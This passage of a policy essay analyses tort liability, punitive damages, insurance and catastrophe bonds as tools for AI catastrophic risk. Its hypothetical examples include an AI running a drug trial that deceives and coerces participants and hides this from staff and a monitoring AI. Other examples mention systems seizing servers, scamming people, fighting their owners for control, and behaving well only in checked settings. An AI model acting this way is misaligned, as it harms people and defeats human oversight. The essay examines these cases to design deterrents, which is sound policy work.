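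The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* addresses this with the example of three people who lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, although any two would have been enough. It treats all three as causes of the loss. By the same reasoning, the website's owner could recover from the operators if they were careless and the law covered this kind of loss, but the owner would still have to identify them.

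A fee set in advance can be based on the chance that one more request will cause the crash. If that chance is one in 10 million at night and one in 20,000 at midday, the expected damage from an extra request is 0.06 cents at night and 30 cents at midday. A flat fee of 5 cents would be about 80 times the expected damage at night but only a sixth of it at midday. A fee per request therefore has to vary with how busy the site is. It should also vary with the kind of request, since a page that Wikimedia has already stored nearby costs it much less to serve than a rare one. Crossref, which maintains a database of research publications, now sets different caps for different types of request, as its *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) describes.

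Agents built on the same model may also act at the same moment. Suppose a site slows down and 1,000 agents each wait exactly ten seconds before trying again. Their requests arrive together and crash the site. If each agent waited a random time between 10 and 70 seconds, about 17 requests would arrive per second. The change takes almost no effort, but an operator who runs ten of the agents can't prevent the crash alone, because the other 990 requests would still arrive together.

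A developer whose model runs 600 of the agents could change them all with one update. If the law split the damage by market share, the developer would also have a stronger reason to do so than an operator with 1 per cent of the agents, because it would save 60 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented and the operator would save only one.

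## Can a charge deter a catastrophe that no one could pay for?

A developer whose agents crash a website can easily pay its share of $6,000. If the same agents shut down a country's hospitals, the developer might be able to pay only a small part of the loss. On AXRP, Weil describes three situations in which victims can't collect. The damages may exceed everything the company and its insurers have, the disaster may have stopped the courts from working, or nobody may be left to sue.

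Companies reach the limit of what they can pay in damages long before a disaster reaches the scale of human extinction. Weil said in 2024 that the largest insurance policies covered up to about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule, so at that value such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Trout estimated in 2025 that insurers could cover about $20 billion. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion at the same value per life, or 500 times Trout's estimate.

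In an essay for Noema, Weil points out that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion, a model that could cause a $200 billion disaster, and a choice of three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
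|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but the developer chooses the basic one. Moving up to the advanced programme would cost the developer another $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected damages.

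Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives better incentives than strict liability here. If courts required the advanced programme, this developer would buy it to escape liability, because it costs $50 million, less than the $60 million the developer expects to pay with the basic one. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, which is the one society needs, the developer would stay with the basic one and risk liability, so negligence law only partly solves the problem.

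A developer may also become more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the court's judgment. It will probably lose everything anyway, so it may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a riskier model that could earn enough to save it.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers while they can still pay. When a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

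*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system has to run a trial of a risky drug and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who sue.

The court first awards each of the 100 participants $100,000 for the injury, or $10 million in total. It then asks how much uninsurable risk the developer took by deploying a system that might behave like this. Suppose the jury finds a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

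The sums rise quickly when the possible disaster is worse. On AXRP, Weil imagines a system that might kill a million people, with odds of one in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with odds of one in a million. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is

*(1/10,000) × 1 million × $10 million = $1 billion*

*(1/1,000,000) × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion*

The punitive damages would therefore be about $81 billion, even if the court counted only people alive today. Nearly all of that comes from the less likely disaster.

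In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's share:

*S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*

*S* is the victim's punitive award, and *N* is the expected uninsurable harm. *C_P* is the compensation for the victim's own injury, and *C_T* is the total for all injuries that courts can compensate. In the drug trial, *C_P / C_T* is $100,000 divided by $10 million, or one hundredth, which gives $20 million.

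*E_P* measures how closely the victim's type of injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, *E_P* is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. *E_A* is the average *E_P* across all the injuries. Suppose deception harmed 50 participants and a simple dosing error harmed the other 50, and *E_P* is 1 for deception and 0.2 for the dosing error. The average is 0.6, so the deceived participants get about $33 million each and the others about $7 million each. The developer still pays $2 billion in total, but more of it is for deception, so the developer has more reason to prevent deception.

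To estimate *N*, Weil suggests that experts test the system for specific ways it could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would act on that ability. If these were 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the risk would be one in 10,000. The total expected harm across the tested scenarios is a minimum, because the experts may have missed some. The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have known at the time. The accident can help show which dangers the developer should have noticed, but the jury should not treat the catastrophe as more likely just because something went wrong.

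### What if most risks give no warning?

Weil first defines *C_T* as the compensable harm the developer should have expected, and later as the harm the system actually did. The difference matters a lot because many risky systems may never cause a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit.

Suppose only one in ten systems as risky as the one in the drug trial causes a smaller accident first. If *C_T* is the $10 million of harm actually done, the developer pays $2 billion in one case out of ten, so it expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. If *C_T* is the expected harm of $1 million, the same formula gives $20 billion in punitive damages, and the developer expects to pay the full $2 billion. Using expected harm therefore applies the damages multiplier for untraced harms to risks that never reach a court.

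But the larger award may be uncollectable too. The table shows what happens if the developer and its insurer can pay $10 billion.

| Chance of a smaller accident first | Punitive award needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 5 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $100 million |

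Weil's method therefore works fully only if the dollar value of the uninsurable risk, divided by the chance of a warning, is no more than the developer can pay. In his AXRP example, that risk is $81 billion, which is more than the developer could pay even if a warning were certain. His proposal still greatly extends the reach of liability.

Weil expects warnings to be reasonably common. A system with a narrow goal may reveal its bad behaviour because it has no reason to avoid getting caught once it has achieved that goal, as in the drug trial. Another may try to take control of its servers and scam people for money, but fail. For the threat to work, he adds, developers only have to expect such accidents to be likely, and if it does work, few of them will happen. He also accepts that the government needs other tools for disasters that would probably come without warning.

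The Hugging Face attack shows that a warning may not lead to a lawsuit. Hugging Face said it could not afford to sue, but a lawyer would probably have taken the case if it had offered the prospect of punitive damages in the billions. OpenAI would then also have had a reason to keep quiet when it traced the intrusion to its own agents. Ramakrishnan warns that liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. To counter this, he suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to look for harmful incidents or report them.

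### Removing the warning and leaving the danger

A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula partly guards against this. Cutting the number of injured participants from 100 to 50 halves the compensation but leaves the punitive total at $2 billion. The developer can lower that total only by reducing the uninsurable risk, which saves money even if the number of small accidents stays the same.

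The safeguard fails if the developer can prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the chance of a small accident is one in five and the award is $10 billion, so the developer expects to pay $2 billion. It then trains the system to behave well in drug trials and similar settings, which cuts the chance of a small accident to one in 50 but leaves the chance of a catastrophe the same. Its expected payment falls to $200 million. A court that knew this would have to award $100 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion, and the developer couldn't pay that award. Weil acknowledges that his scheme could fail in this way, but he sees no strong reason to expect it.

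### Juries and tiny probabilities

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If the jury believes an expert who puts the chance at one in 100,000, the damages rise from $80 billion to $800 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that such estimates will vary wildly and give developers little guidance on what to fix, so developers may benefit more from hiring good lawyers than from improving safety.

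Weil replies that juries needn't be precise as long as they are right on average. He also points out that regulators face the same problem. They have to judge how large a risk is to decide which precautions are worth the cost, and they must do so before the system has failed in a way that reveals the risk.

His reply about regulators is convincing, but juries' errors do not average out when some awards are too large to collect. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, which is also the most the developer can pay. If half of juries award $1 billion and half award $19 billion, the average award is correct, but the developer pays either $1 billion or $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion.

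The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler calculation in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly and escapes human control. Hanson reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, for example when a system tries to hide its plans and fails. The owner would be strictly liable for

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

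*H* is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose *M*, a minimum amount, and *F*, a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it carelessly
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control
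- it stole other people's property

In the drug trial, the system acted as an agent and deceived people, and its owner may have monitored it carelessly. If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3, those three conditions bring the damages to $20 million × 3³, or $540 million. If all eight conditions were met, the damages would be about $131 billion. Because *M* is added to the harm, an attack that causes almost no provable loss can still lead to large damages.

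A jury using Hanson's formula doesn't have to estimate the chance of extinction, and people who disagree about that chance could still agree on the rule. Weil objects on the AXRP podcast that the formula gives every condition the same weight and that many of the conditions are matters of degree. For example, deciding that the drug-trial system could do "a wide range of tasks" would triple the award to $1.62 billion. Weil's formula is meant to measure the right quantity, but awards under Hanson's are probably easier to predict. A legislature could combine the two approaches by writing into law a fixed formula that roughly matches the risks experts find in tests. Weil says he would welcome that, but he doesn't think the science is ready.

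### The constitutional limit

American law would currently block most of these awards. Courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer may create a large risk without either. Weil considers it unlikely that courts will drop this requirement themselves. Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's much simpler proposal to multiply damages when most harms go untraced. A state legislature could remove the requirement.

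The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), Utah's courts had awarded a couple $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages against their insurer. The Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The ratio in Weil's drug trial is 200 to one. At nine to one, the participants would get $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion risk.

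Weil notes that some precedents support higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on such people.

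Weil thinks a statute could ease the Supreme Court's concern about fairness by warning developers in advance, although it could not overrule the Constitution. A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty payable to the state. Such a penalty is not subject to the same ratio, though it has its own constitutional limits. Insurance law would also have to change in some states. California and New York, for example, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them from its own assets.

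### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes that the government charge for the risk before the system exists. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, any developer that trains a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for insurers. The fee would equal the expected uninsurable harm, so for the drug-trial system it would be $2 billion.

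An advance fee doesn't depend on whether the system ever causes a smaller accident, and it also works on developers that underestimate the risk. The government couldn't compensate anyone after extinction, as Trout acknowledges, so for that risk his scheme is only a harm-based fee.

Someone still has to estimate the risk. The United States used to charge nuclear operators for government cover according to each plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout would instead estimate the risk by surveying experts every year, including developers, who know things about their systems that regulators don't.

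The survey would pay for honest answers through a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

*score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)*

Suppose experts are asked whether a model has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, they predict that 15 per cent of the group will say yes, but 30 per cent do. Those who said yes each score log(30/15), or +0.69, and those who said no each score log(70/85), or −0.19. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions of how the group will answer.

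This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects that belief to be more common than a sceptic would expect it to be. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, so she expects to score best by answering honestly. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest too and the group is large enough.

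But the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If the experts are all sincerely mistaken, they still collect their payments and the fee is wrong. A developer also has a strong reason to lie when its answer could reduce a $2 billion fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, using mostly independent experts, and punishing collusion heavily. He says the method needs more testing.

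For extinction risks, the fee would depend almost entirely on survey estimates that nobody can check, so the survey results would in effect determine which models anyone could train. An estimated one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives a fee of $80 billion, which would stop almost any training run, while a one-in-a-billion chance gives $80 million, which a large developer could easily pay.

Trout also proposes basing the fee on the computing power used in training. A fee based on computing power alone would have the same fault as the nuclear charge, so the survey would also have to cover each developer's safeguards.

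Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through *quadratic financing*, in which the government tops up private contributions and gives more to projects with many backers. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. This favours research that is useful to the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to fund.

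### Selling the risk to investors

Investors already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying *catastrophe bonds*. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a high annual return. If a catastrophe defined in the bond happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, because it would already be in the fund.

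Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand a total return of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Even $500 million is half of the $1 billion in property damage at which the Future of Life Institute's model bill would start to apply. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

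The bonds might do more for prevention than for compensation. The developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so a safer developer would pay less. On a $100 million bond, paying 14 per cent instead of 10 would add $4 million a year. That may have little effect on a company that, by Reti and Weil's account, already spends hundreds of millions on safety and compliance. But investors who refused to buy a developer's bonds at any plausible price would send a useful public signal. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from this market.

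Defining when the fund should pay would also be hard. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be quick but could miss disasters that nobody thought to define. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but would weaken each company's incentive to be careful. Whichever trigger was chosen, the worst disasters might leave no financial system to make the payments.

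### Making rivals pay

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. Suppose a model causes $50 billion of damage and its developer can pay $10 billion. The others would share the remaining $40 billion in proportion to the risk each poses, so a developer that accounted for 10 per cent of their combined risk would pay $4 billion.

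Friedman expects this to make rivals watch each other. They know far more about one another's technology than a regulator does. A developer that discovers a better safety method now has reasons to keep it secret, but under his plan it could save money by giving it away. The developers might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, or agree to slow down together.

The plan barely changes the incentives of the developer that causes the disaster, because that developer still can't lose more than it has. It works only if the other developers can find out what that developer is doing and make it stop. They would need access to secret models, and competition law might restrict their agreements. Friedman suggests measuring risk partly by computing power and AI revenue, but then a large, careful developer would pay more than a small, reckless one.

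Sharing liability among developers would also leave most of the damages from a catastrophe unpaid. Five developers with $10 billion each could together pay $50 billion, which is 0.5 per cent of the damages for a million deaths. A disaster that used up all of that money could bankrupt the most careful developers along with the one that caused it.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear operators already share losses in a similar way under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires them to insure against accidents but limits what they have to pay. The owner of each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5 per cent for claims and legal costs. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion.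 Congress would decide what to do about any further damage. In 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

That would have covered Three Mile Island, the worst American accident, many times over, but it would have fallen far short of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which the Japanese government estimated five years later at about $190 billion.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the amount. Trout points out that a cap need not weaken the incentive to be careful, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the law sets the cap well above that limit and requires insurance up to the cap, the developer has more at stake than before. He doubts that raising the cap far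 beyond $200 billion would make developers more careful, although it could lead them to scale back their activity. Insurers would have to offer far more cover than they do now to reach such a figure.

Trout thinks the inspections matter as much as the money. Nuclear plant owners who insure through the industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two senior executives lost their jobs. The institute's power also depended on a real threat of government action, so its record is not evidence that insurance would work without a regulator.

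Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so a regulator can order operators to do it, and liability mainly has to pay for the few accidents that remain. Nobody knows how to do the same for very capable AI systems. Weil wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, to give them a reason to learn how or to wait. Removing the cap on liability would achieve nothing by itself if no company could pay for such an outcome, so his argument depends on the punitive damages he would add for near misses.

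### Should liability or regulation come first?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, regard liability as a stopgap until proper regulation exists and a useful addition to it afterwards. One of their main reasons is that liability handles very large harms poorly. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous, and a company can't pay more than it has. Cases can take years or even decades, and most settle without creating new law. The companies most eager to release powerful models may also be those that most underestimate the danger, whereas regulation applies regardless of what a company believes or owns.

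Weil would put liability at the centre and use regulation to fill the gaps. He argues that the safety rules a regulator could confidently write today are mostly ones that developers would follow anyway if they expected to pay for harm. Rules are good at getting companies to adopt known precautions but bad at getting them to discover new ones. He would answer the other objections with a law passed before the first big case, so that developers know what they will owe, and with mandatory insurance, so that an overconfident developer has to convince a more cautious insurer.

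The two sides partly agree. Weil calls compulsory insurance "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, since a developer that can't get insurance isn't allowed to deploy its system. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep liability even under strong regulation, partly because companies find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But they disagree about what to do when a near miss is unlikely, or when the risk is too large for any damages award or insurance policy to cover. In those cases liability has no effect, but a rule against deploying the system might.

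Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are emerging, and that independent experts or officials must have the legal power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. He also suggests making a company's directors personally liable if it causes a catastrophe without having hired independent investigators. The directors could not pay for the catastrophe either, but they would still have something to lose once their company was bankrupt.

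Weil gives his own list of problems that liability can't solve, most of it in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024). It includes catastrophes that come without warning, underfunded safety research, releases rushed because a rival is catching up, and foreign developers with no assets to seize. It also includes harm to elections or public debate, which seldom gives anyone a claim for damages, and harm by governments, which the law often protects from lawsuits.

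He adds elsewhere that even a fully liable developer may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, so it may need security rules and direct help from its own government.

Liability could lose most of its deterrent effect if governments took over the leading laboratories. Even a government that allowed people to sue it would pay the damages with public money, and Weil expects officials to care more about political consequences than financial ones. He suggests building a duty to obey the law into agents that work for governments.
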